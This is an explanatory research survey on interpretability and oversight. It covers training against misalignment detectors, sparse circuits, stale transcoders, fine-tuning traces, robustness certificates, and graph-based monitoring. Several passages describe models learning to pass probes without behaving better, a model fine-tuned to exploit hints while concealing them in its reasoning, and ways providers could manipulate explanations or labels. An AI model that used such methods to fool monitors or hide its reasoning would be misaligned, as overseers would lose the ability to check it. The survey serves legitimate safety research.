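The company with the loan model could leave the graph out of the training objective and use it only to choose among finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) uses a simple example to argue that this is much safer.

Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas would produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. If the developer trains 1,000 models without using the test, 100 are aligned. The test passes 90 of those and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains on the test instead, nearly every model may pass, and a passing model's chance of being aligned probably stays close to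 10%.

The 50% comes from arithmetic, but the 10% is a guess about what training would produce. The experiment with fixed probes makes that guess more plausible, because its models learned to pass the probes without behaving much better.

Selection takes a lot of training, since only 18% of the models in the example pass and the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that does. It also needs a reasonably good test. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The ideas may also succeed or fail together, in which case trying more of them won't help much. Real developers also choose their next idea based on what scored well last time, so many rounds of selection start to resemble training on the score.

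Developers put the least pressure on a tool when they use it to find out what went wrong. The loan company might use the graph to find a batch of biased past decisions in the training data, then remove them. This changes what the model learns without rewarding it for having a clean graph. But if the company tries one fix after another and stops as soon as the graph looks clean, it is again selecting a model by its graph. This still puts less pressure on the tool than including the graph's score in the training objective, because ten pass-or-fail checks give the company only ten yes-or-no answers, while training can adjust every weight at every step to improve the score.

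### The case for keeping tools out of training

A tool that helped train a model is a poor choice for checking the finished model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers who do it will be unable to see a model's reasoning when they most need to.

In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda (2026) considers this the strongest objection but doesn't think it justifies a ban on research. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers already train on outputs, which models can also game, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently. Some goals may be easier to specify through internals, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model detecting that it is being watched. Nanda also notes that interpretability hasn't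 yet proved reliable enough to serve as the final check.

The comparison with training on outputs is limited, because a developer can still look inside a model that has learned to game its output training. A developer who also trains on the internals needs another check that works where the first tool fails. One way to test this would be to train a model against one tool, then measure how much worse the others become at detecting the bad behaviour that remains.

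Nanda expected regularly updated probes to do more damage than fixed ones, because a model might develop representations that no simple probe can read. The later probe experiments didn't support this. New probes could detect harmfulness after both kinds of training, though only in models of modest size and with fairly light fine-tuning.

Goodfire's *Intentional Design* makes a more practical case for using the tools. Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and start again, at enormous expense, and they can't steer the model during training. Goodfire builds interpretability tools, so it has a stake in the answer, but the complaint is fair. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* suggests a compromise in which developers train on some measures of alignment and hold others in reserve. That seems sensible if the measures fail in different ways, but two graphs based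 on the same transcoder would both miss a cause hidden in the attention patterns.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Developers can also make a model easier to explain without rewarding any particular explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with most weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

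The models learned from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they used pruning software to find the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed each part outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

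One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a good score for the pruned circuit, because the researchers used the circuit to predict new behavior in the full model.

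Forcing weights to zero puts little direct pressure on the explanation, since the researchers only look for circuits after training. But the pruning software does optimise the explanation. It adjusts its choice of nodes to reduce

$$\text{task loss} + \text{a penalty on circuit size},$$

and neither term measures whether the circuit works the way the full model does. Gao and colleagues checked that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance. They also acknowledge that their use of average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

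In February 2026, another researcher trained similar models on simple stories and got mostly similar results. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. The researcher then replaced a pronoun task with a nonsense version, in which the circuit had to produce "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, instead of "he" and "she". The pruning software found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size was some indication of the problem, but 30 nodes is still few enough to make a convincing circuit for something the model doesn't do.

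The circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the person's name, but in the pruned circuit it spread its attention evenly over every word. This still worked because pruning had kept only parts that respond strongly to names, so the other words added almost nothing. Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names in the circuit.

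A third task used sentences about two people, where the correct pronoun referred to the first. The researcher pruned the model using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. A circuit can get all of these right by looking at the second person and choosing the opposite gender, but it will fail whenever both people have the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced circuits that did well on the original sentences, and many of those circuits almost always failed on same-gender sentences. The full model got 81% of the same-gender sentences right, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

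These results count against the pruning method, but they don't show that sparse models are a mistake or that Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong. The replication replaced removed parts with zeros instead of averages because this gave smaller circuits, and the researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, a circuit for matching pronouns would have needed about 100 nodes.

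The pruned models could also exploit the network's final rescaling step. Removing most of a network shrinks its residual stream, and this step then amplifies the little that remains. When the researcher froze the rescaling factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They handled same-gender sentences better in the larger model but worse in the smaller one, so freezing wasn't a complete solution.

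Another researcher replied that similar false circuits had appeared in graphs of weight components, and recommended adversarial removals, which help there. The adversary needs limits, such as having to use the same removals for a whole batch of prompts. Otherwise, it can exploit random noise to break even a correct circuit.

Attribution graphs may have less of this problem. Their pruning ranks nodes by influence and doesn't search for whichever set gives the best answer, so according to the replication they should be more faithful, though nobody had checked. That advantage would disappear if a developer trained models or transcoders to improve the graph's scores.

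Later work on sparsity has had mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests that even single weights in these models can be interpreted. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation. Sparse models won't replace the ones companies sell, since Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

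### Transcoders that go out of date

Training can also make an explanation unreliable by changing the model, without any change to the tool. *Believe it or Not* (Singhal and Kumar, 2026) used reinforcement learning to make a small Gemma model exploit hints in multiple-choice questions. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without them. Its written reasoning looked plausible and never mentioned the hints.

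They then ran the fine-tuned model through public cross-layer transcoders that other researchers had trained on the original model. They expected the transcoders to reconstruct activations badly wherever fine-tuning had added new computation. The errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two transcoder features that had not been active in the original model were active on every prompt they tested.

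An auditor could therefore see that the model had changed, and roughly where, but working out what the change did was much harder. The hint-specific part of the signal was about a tenth the size of the total change, and the transcoders couldn't separate it from harmless changes in answer format.

Singhal and Kumar also compared prompts with correct hints to prompts with wrong ones. The patterns of reconstruction errors were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof that the model had learned a general way of concealing hints, regardless of the hint's content. But harmless formatting changes would also appear in both sets of prompts, and since most of the total change wasn't specific to hints, they could produce a high correlation on their own. Likewise, the two new features may be part of a hiding mechanism or may just reflect a new style of answer.

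### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some kinds of fine-tuning are much easier to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same ordinary web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

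$$\delta = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}.$$

The researchers averaged this difference over 10,000 web texts at each of the first five tokens. The difference reflected the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the difference into words, they got "culinary" for a model trained on false baking facts, and "cat" and "kitty" for a model trained on lists of numbers that had made it fond of cats. Adding a scaled-up version of the difference to a model's activations made the model write text like its fine-tuning data.

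The researchers gave these clues to a language model acting as an auditor and let it send up to five prompts to the models. The auditor identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the clues, the best auditor did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method doesn't require a transcoder or a prior guess about what to look for, but it does require the original model.

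The traces seem to come from overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so the model can do slightly better by representing that theme all the time. Mixing unrelated pretraining text into the data removes most of the traces. One unrelated document for every ten narrow ones weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts, no auditor reliably identified the purpose. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, so hiding the traces can also weaken the intended training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

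Fine-tuning a model only on loan applications might therefore leave obvious evidence. A provider would probably leave much less by penalising ethnicity's influence during ordinary chat training, because the loan applications would be a small part of a varied dataset.

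## What robustness certificates do and do not guarantee

A robustness certificate is a proof that an output cannot change under any alteration up to a stated size, including alterations nobody has thought of yet. It does not rely on finding traces of tampering in the model, which a more careful attacker can hide. Researchers have certificates for circuits, GNN explainers and some simpler explanations. The ones for circuits and GNN explainers all treat the model's weights as fixed, so they offer no protection against adversarial fine-tuning.

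### Turning a vote into a radius

Many certificates rely on randomised smoothing, which means running a method on many randomly altered copies of its input and taking the majority answer. If a classifier labels 95% of the noisy copies of a photograph as "cat", a small change to the photograph can shift only a limited number of those votes, and researchers can calculate the limit. They use the margin of the vote to calculate a guaranteed radius, the largest change that cannot reverse the majority. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) used randomised smoothing in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* to guarantee that a saliency map would keep a certain number of its top-ranked pixels after a small change to the image.

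*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the examples researchers use to find a circuit. To find a circuit for "African crocodile", a researcher collects photographs of crocodiles, scores each component of the network on them and keeps the highest-scoring components. A different set of photographs may give a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured the same kind of instability in language models.

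The certified version deletes each photograph with probability $p$, rediscovers the circuit from the photographs that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component is *in* if it appears in more than a share $t$ of the circuits, and *out* if it is missing from more than a share $t$. In all other cases the method abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit. The guaranteed radius, counted in photographs added, removed or swapped, is

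$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - t)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

To see where this comes from, suppose someone swaps $r$ of the photographs. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all $r$ of them, and the run is the same as it would have been before the swap. The swap can therefore affect at most a share $1 - p^r$ of the runs. A component that was in keeps its majority as long as

$$t - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5,$$

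and solving this for $r$ gives the formula.

With $t = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, the formula gives $\log 0.55 / \log 0.9 \approx 5.67$, so the radius is 5. Five swaps can lower a component's share from 0.95 to 0.54 at worst, which is still a majority, but six could lower it to 0.48. Raising $p$ increases the radius but leaves fewer photographs in each run, only about five out of 50 when $p$ is 0.9.

Anani and colleagues prove only that a component's majority can't reverse within the radius. This is weaker than the guarantee they state, which is that the certified circuit stays the same for every set of examples within the radius. A component whose share fell from 0.95 to 0.54 would keep its majority but miss the threshold, so running the method on the new examples would drop it from the circuit. A component on which the method had abstained could also enter it. Two sets of examples within the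 radius can therefore produce different certified circuits, although no component can be certified as inside the circuit for one set and outside it for the other.

The certificate takes little time to compute because the software scores each photograph once and reuses the scores. On an image classifier, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary circuit. Because the vote is based on a sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than with certainty.

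### What the certified circuits leave out

Anani and colleagues tested the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, a vision transformer, and GPT-2 small. The table compares ordinary and certified circuits, each at the size that gave the best accuracy. ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to misclassify.

| Model and test | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of ordinary circuit | Accuracy of certified circuit | Size of ordinary circuit | Size of certified circuit |
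|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, harder indirect object with added distractions | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

Circuit sizes are given as shares of the network's channels or connections. On the vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed in accuracy by only about two percentage points.

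The certified circuits' high accuracy on ImageNet-A counts against them as explanations. The full model recognises 7% of these photographs and the circuits recognise 94%, so on most photographs the circuit can't be showing how the model reached its answer. The test is also lenient, because each class's circuit is tested only on photographs of that class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

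The certified circuits do better partly because they drop components that matter for only some of the examples. For the class "digital watch", the method kept channels that respond to watch faces and abstained on channels that respond mainly to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues count this as an advantage, because wrists are a spurious cue. But an auditor looking for bias needs to find the spurious cues that the model relies on.

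The certified circuit for a loan model could omit the model's most important component in this way. Suppose an auditor has 50 applications, five of which mention ethnicity, and the model's ethnicity features matter only for those five. With $p = 0.9$, all five are missing from 59% of the runs. The ethnicity features can then appear in at most 41% of the circuits, so the method abstains on them and leaves them out of the certified circuit.

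The radius in the main image experiments was 1, which covers swapping one photograph out of 50 but not a provider who chooses all 50. Larger radii need more data. With 1,000 photographs per class, circuits with a radius of 59 were still more accurate than ordinary ones.

The radii reported for GPT-2 small, which go up to 59 with only 100 prompts, deserve some caution. Most of them use $p = 0.99$, so on average one prompt remains in each run, and in 37% of runs none does. If an empty run counts as a circuit with no connections, no connection can appear in more than 63% of circuits, so none can meet the thresholds of 85% to 95%. If the software instead redraws until at least one prompt remains, the argument behind the formula gives a weaker guarantee, which for Greater-Than would cover 29 swapped prompts instead of the reported 50.

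### Limiting how many votes an edit can touch

XGNNCert, the certified GNN explainer in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, also uses voting. It divides the input graph by a fixed rule instead of deleting parts at random, so its guarantee holds with certainty.

The rule assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of, for example, 70 groups. Each group gives a fragment of the input graph, containing only the edges in that group. The fragments are too sparse to explain, so the software pads each one with every possible edge from about 30% of the other groups, whether or not the input graph has those edges. An attacker can't affect the padding, because it is the same for every graph with the same nodes.

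The GNN then classifies all 70 padded fragments, and the most common label becomes the prediction. In each fragment with that label, the explainer scores the edges and gives one vote to each edge in the top 30%. The final explanation is the set of edges in the input graph with the most votes.

Adding or removing one edge changes only one fragment, so $M$ edits can change at most $M$ fragments. Each changed fragment can move one vote from the leading answer to a rival, which narrows the gap by two. If a molecule gets 50 votes for toxic and 20 for harmless, the gap is 30, and 14 edits can't change the answer.

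The same counting also gives a guarantee for the explanation. Suppose the explanation has six edges and the auditor wants at least two of them to remain. An attacker would have to raise five other edges, existing or added, above the second-strongest edge in the explanation. If that edge has 40 votes and the fifth-strongest rival has 27, the gap is 13, so six edits aren't enough. The certified size is the smaller of the two limits, which in this example is six.

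The researchers tested artificial graphs that contain a house-shaped pattern. On average, at least two of the pattern's edges would stay in the explanation even if an attacker changed 6.2 edges. That is a large attack on graphs with about 16 edges, but two edges are less than half of the pattern. Without the padding, the certified number of edge changes was zero. Against the two-edit attack by Li, Pang and colleagues, XGNNCert lost at most 7.4% of its explanatory edges across five datasets, while an earlier defence without a proof lost between 48% and 84%.

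XGNNCert's explanations were stable but mostly wrong on one of those datasets, which contains molecules whose label depends on a fluoride and a carbonyl group. The attack changed only 1.4% of the explanatory edges, but even without an attack, only about 40% of those edges belonged to the groups that determine the label, compared with 53% for the original explainer. The vote protects an edge because the explainer selects it repeatedly, which can happen even when the edge is not part of the correct explanation.

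### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify something closer to faithfulness. They use neural network verification, in which software proves that no input within a given region can produce a forbidden output. To check a circuit $C$ against the whole network $G$, they feed the same input to both and ask the verifier to prove that

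$$\| f_C(z) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ within a small distance of a chosen image. Unlike a test on sampled images, the proof covers the infinitely many images in between. The search starts from the whole network and tries removing each component in turn. It discards a component only if the verifier can still prove agreement without it.

On four sets of small images, including handwritten digits and traffic signs, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the verified circuits did, but they had about one to three more components on average. Each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for sampling.

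A second certificate covers the values that replace the removed parts of the network, which a dishonest provider could otherwise choose to its advantage. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit still matches the network when the removed parts take any values they could produce across a region of inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements met this standard.

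Even a perfect match doesn't single out one circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a toy network whose output combines six units with XOR, which is true when its two inputs differ:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

The pairs cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. The unit $v_1$ reproduces it on its own. So do $v_2$ and $v_4$ together, because combining $x_1$ with ($x_1$ XOR $x_2$) gives $x_2$. These two circuits share no units, and both match the network on every input, but neither would if any of its units were removed. According to the first, the network reads $x_2$ directly, and according to the second, it uses $x_1$ and then cancels it out. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes the general point that such proofs certify how a circuit behaves but don't identify a unique true circuit.

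The toy network also contains the cancelling decoys described earlier. In the circuit made up of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone gives wrong answers, but removing both does not. A search that tries only single removals could therefore report all three as essential. Hadad and colleagues define a stricter standard, under which no component or *group* of components can safely be removed. They prove that removing components one at a time meets this standard if the verifier checks changes to the inputs and to the replacement values together, and if the values it allows satisfy certain conditions.

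### Certificates for language models

Verification of this kind doesn't yet work on large modern models. To work around this, Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, rebuilt a model the size of GPT-2 small so that a solver could check part of it. Somani replaced some attention heads with short symbolic programs and proved that a circuit with three connections chooses the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 fixed prompts. The choice also stays the same under any small change to the activations just before the output. The proof applies only to the rebuilt model.

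Somani's failed attempts are more relevant to fine-tuning. In a much smaller model, ordinary training after the programs were in place restored performance by bypassing them. When Somani changed the training to make the replaced heads matter, the mechanism moved to a later head. A circuit diagram drawn before this training would have been out of date after it, even though nobody was trying to deceive an auditor. In the larger model, Somani froze every weight outside the programs and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of those weights so that any later change could be detected.

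In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) certified 220 of 223 claims about unmodified language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim is that a small set of attention heads carries the answer to a task. To test it, they copied those heads' outputs from a run on a different prompt and checked whether the model switched to that prompt's answer. They repeated the test until the evidence was strong enough that a false claim would pass with probability at most $\alpha$.

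The number of tests needed is, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*},$$

where $D^*$ is the evidence that one test provides against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $D^*$ is 0.01, that means about 300 tests. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of tests is enough. This can happen when an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, because two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

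These certificates protect against bad luck in the choice of tests. When He and colleagues took estimates from 100 prompts at face value, they accepted 38% of the false claims that were close to the threshold. But a certified claim can stop being true if training continues. In one small recurrent network, the smallest set of units that carried the answer shrank from four to three between two checkpoints, even though accuracy stayed at or near 100%.

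### Does any certificate cover a fine-tuned model?

An auditor can certify the fine-tuned model from scratch, but the new certificate would cover whatever circuit the discovery method now finds, including a misleading one. If an attack like CircuitBreaker changed the components' scores consistently across images, the vote would probably certify the attacker's diagram.

A certificate can carry over from one model to another only if it allows the weights to vary. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) do this for explanations based on the input gradient. They let each weight vary within an interval, for example within 2.5% of its value, and compute the lowest and highest gradient that any combination of weights could produce.

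If a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, its gradient is 6. If each weight can change by up to 2.5% in either direction, the gradient must lie between 5.70 and 6.30. The range widens quickly with depth. In a chain of ten weights, the gradient could be anywhere from 22% below its original value to 28% above.

Wicker and colleagues kept the ranges narrow by penalising their width during training, which lowered accuracy by 3% to 5% on two sets of medical images. They could then certify that changing each weight by up to 2.5% would not move the explanation into a corner of the image, as in the attack that Heo and colleagues had carried out with picture frames. They could not certify networks trained in the usual way. They offer no guarantee for changes larger than 2.5%, and they note that some set of weights outside that range will always corrupt the explanation.

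Counterfactual explanations have similar certificates. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) shows how to guarantee that advice such as "you would have got the loan with €3,000 more income" remains correct for every model whose weights are within a set distance of the original's.

| Certificate | What may vary | What the proof rules out | Covers changed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
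| Anani and colleagues | The examples: up to $r$ added, removed or swapped | A reversal of the majority vote on a certified component | No |
| XGNNCert | The input graph: a limited number of edges | The loss of more than a set number of explanatory edges | No |
| Hadad and colleagues | The input, and the values that replace removed parts | A difference above $\delta$ between circuit and model | No |
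| Somani | The activations just before the output, on 1,280 prompts | A wrong choice of quotation mark by the circuit | No |
| He and colleagues | Only the random choice of tests | A false claim passing more often than $\alpha$ | No |
| *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* | The weights, within a set distance | A counterfactual that no longer works | Yes, within that distance |
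| Wicker and colleagues | The input, or each weight by a set percentage | A gradient outside the calculated range | Yes, within that percentage |

None of these certificates covers an attribution graph, and the two that allow changed weights don't cover circuits.

### What a certificate against fine-tuning would have to bound

A certificate for circuits or attribution graphs would first need to define which models it covers. A simple definition is every model whose weights differ from the original's by no more than a fixed percentage. An auditor with both sets of weights can check this, but a provider can change the weights by more than the limit. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) instead calculates a range that contains every weight training could reach if an attacker altered a limited part of the training data. That would help against an outsider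 who tampers with the data, but not against a provider who controls the whole training process.

The most natural set of models for a certificate to cover would be all those that give nearly the same outputs, since a provider who wants to avoid being noticed has to keep the outputs nearly unchanged. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) takes this approach, allowing any change to the weights that barely changes the predictions on realistic data. This suits counterfactuals because they are claims about outputs. But no single circuit diagram could be correct for every model with the same outputs, because a circuit is a claim about what happens inside the model.

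In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) proved that even for counterfactuals, computing robustness to plausible changes in a model is NP-complete, which in practice rules out exact methods for large networks. They offer a probabilistic estimate instead.

The certificate would also have to bound the right quantity. Guaranteeing that the graph stays the same would be a mistake, because a tool that drew one graph for every model would pass. What has to stay small is the graph's error. For all permitted weights $w$ and every group of components $g$, the certificate would need to show that

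$$|\, s_w(g) - e_w(g) \,| \le \delta,$$

where $s_w(g)$ is the effect that the graph attributes to the group and $e_w(g)$ is the real change in the output when someone removes it. The bound has to cover groups to catch cancelling decoys. For an attribution graph, it would also have to let the model recompute its attention after each removal, and to allow for differences between transcoders.

The proofs by Hadad and colleagues come closest because they compare a circuit with the model itself. Extending them would require letting the weights vary as well as the input, and the calculation already takes up to 50 minutes for a small image classifier.

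## How overseers can rely on graph evidence

Researchers use attribution graphs and similar scores to catch wrong answers, label a model's features and trace unwanted behaviour to its source. These tools often do better than simpler alternatives, but their developers have mostly tested them where nobody was trying to fool them. An overseer therefore has to decide how far to trust a graph and what else to check.

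### Judging an answer by the shape of its graph

In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. The model can answer incorrectly even when the documents contain the correct answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict from an attribution graph whether an answer is correct.

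The graphs in this work are coarser than Ameisen and colleagues', because each node is a whole token of the question, the documents or the answer. The researchers trace the effects between transcoder features, then add up the features at each token. For Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, the graphs of correct answers had longer paths, denser links and influence spread over many tokens. Wrong answers depended more on a few dominant tokens, which gave their graphs a higher maximum PageRank. The classifier's inputs are each token's PageRank, number of links and link weights, along with several measures of the whole graph.

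On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the classifier improved accuracy by 11.53% on average over asking the same model whether its answer was correct. That is a weak baseline. Outperforming a classifier that reads the model's activations directly would be harder, and would be better evidence that the graph itself helps.

Guo and colleagues also used the graphs to design a repair. The graphs showed that when the model answered wrongly, it drew less on the question and more on passages that only superficially matched it. In early layers, the researchers therefore strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the answer. On 667 questions whose documents included distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This improvement supports the diagnosis better than the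 classifier's accuracy does, because it came from intervening on the model.

Their main tests didn't include an adversary, and using PageRank may bring back a weakness to link farms. Node influence resists link farms because its backward walk never restarts, but ordinary PageRank does restart. Someone who writes a retrieved web page can add words, each of which becomes a node with its own share of the restarts. Filler words with many weak links could spread out the PageRank and make a wrong answer look more like a right one. This might not work in practice, because the researchers retrieve a fixed amount of text and the classifier also uses measures that filler could push the other way. Splitting a feature would have no effect here, because the software adds up the parts on the same token.

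*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) applies a similar idea to the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The method draws a graph for each step and reduces the graph's structure to a fixed list of numbers, which the paper calls a structural fingerprint. A classifier then uses the fingerprint to predict whether the step is correct. The method assumes that the graph is a true record of the computation, so it doesn't account for the possibility that someone has distorted the graph.

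Both classifiers look for mistakes, not bad reasons. A loan model that uses ethnicity can match the bank's past decision, and its graph may be as deep and well connected as any other.

### Tracing bad answers to a feature

At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for the features behind unwanted answers. They produced a ranked list of features at one middle layer instead of a graph. Each feature's score estimates how much less likely an answer would become if the feature returned to its average level:

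$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big).$$

Here $a$ is the model's activation at a token, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $d$ is the feature's direction. The gradient $g$ measures how the loss on the answer changes with the activation. A lower loss means the model gives the answer a higher probability. Suppose the activation along $d$ is 5, its average is 1, and the gradient in that direction is −0.2. Then $\delta$ is 0.8, so returning the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 0.8. The researchers calculated the difference in scores between a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt, then averaged it over many pairs.

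One of their models had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. Another sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature, which was linked to outrage and inflammatory political writing, came first on both lists. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. The top 100 features on each list also included more that could change the behaviour than did the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

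The score is only an approximation, and it can be badly wrong if the gradient changes between the feature's actual and average levels. The two case studies also didn't test a model trained to evade the method. Such a model might succeed, because the method uses the model's own gradients, which Anders and colleagues showed how to alter without changing outputs on real data. But an attacker would find it much easier to hide a feature that causes the behavior under investigation than to make an unrelated one look responsible. The researchers strengthen or suppress each of the top 100 features and look at the answers, which would show that the unrelated feature wasn't responsible. They also test the features from the activation comparison and some random ones, but they typically work with about two million features, so they would probably miss a responsible feature that was in neither the top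 100 nor the activation comparison.

### Letting a language model write the labels

Labelling and grouping the nodes of one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to do this instead. The model describes each feature based on five texts that activate the feature and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about \$0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and \$0.60 for one with around 585 features.

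The researchers compared these groups with groups made by humans on 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In another, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Groups | Found the right feature | Found the right texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
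| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 graphs for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the intermediate step is Texas. Suppressing those groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism.

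Patel and colleagues didn't test the labels against manipulation, and their two measures probably wouldn't detect it. If a provider changed which five texts activate a feature most, the description would fit the new texts, and the feature could still score well. A cause split into many weak features might also never get its own group. The labelling model receives the 50 most influential features first, creates most of the groups from those, and then fits the rest into existing groups where it can.

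Labels based on what activates a unit can also miss its effect even when nobody has interfered. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

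Arora and colleagues base both the labels and the groups in *ADAG* on measurements of what drives a feature and which outputs it affects. On questions about state capitals, the automatic labels predicted effects on the outputs better than human labels did, with an average correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.65 for the human labels. The automatic and human labels were about equally good at predicting which words drove the features. To make the automatic labels misleading, an attacker would have to change the measurements on the auditor's own prompts, which is harder than replacing a few top examples.

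### How far Anthropic trusts its tools

Anthropic's interpretability team has more reason than most to want such tools to work. Lindsey says that investigations of recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to that thinking. OpenAI has reported that its GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

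The team therefore wants more white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations directly. It already runs such monitors in production, and they can catch problems that reading the output would miss. But according to Lindsey, the methods aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. Because this judgement is about monitoring, it shouldn't count as an endorsement of attribution graphs, even as a secondary defence. Translating activations into text has gone better than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult.

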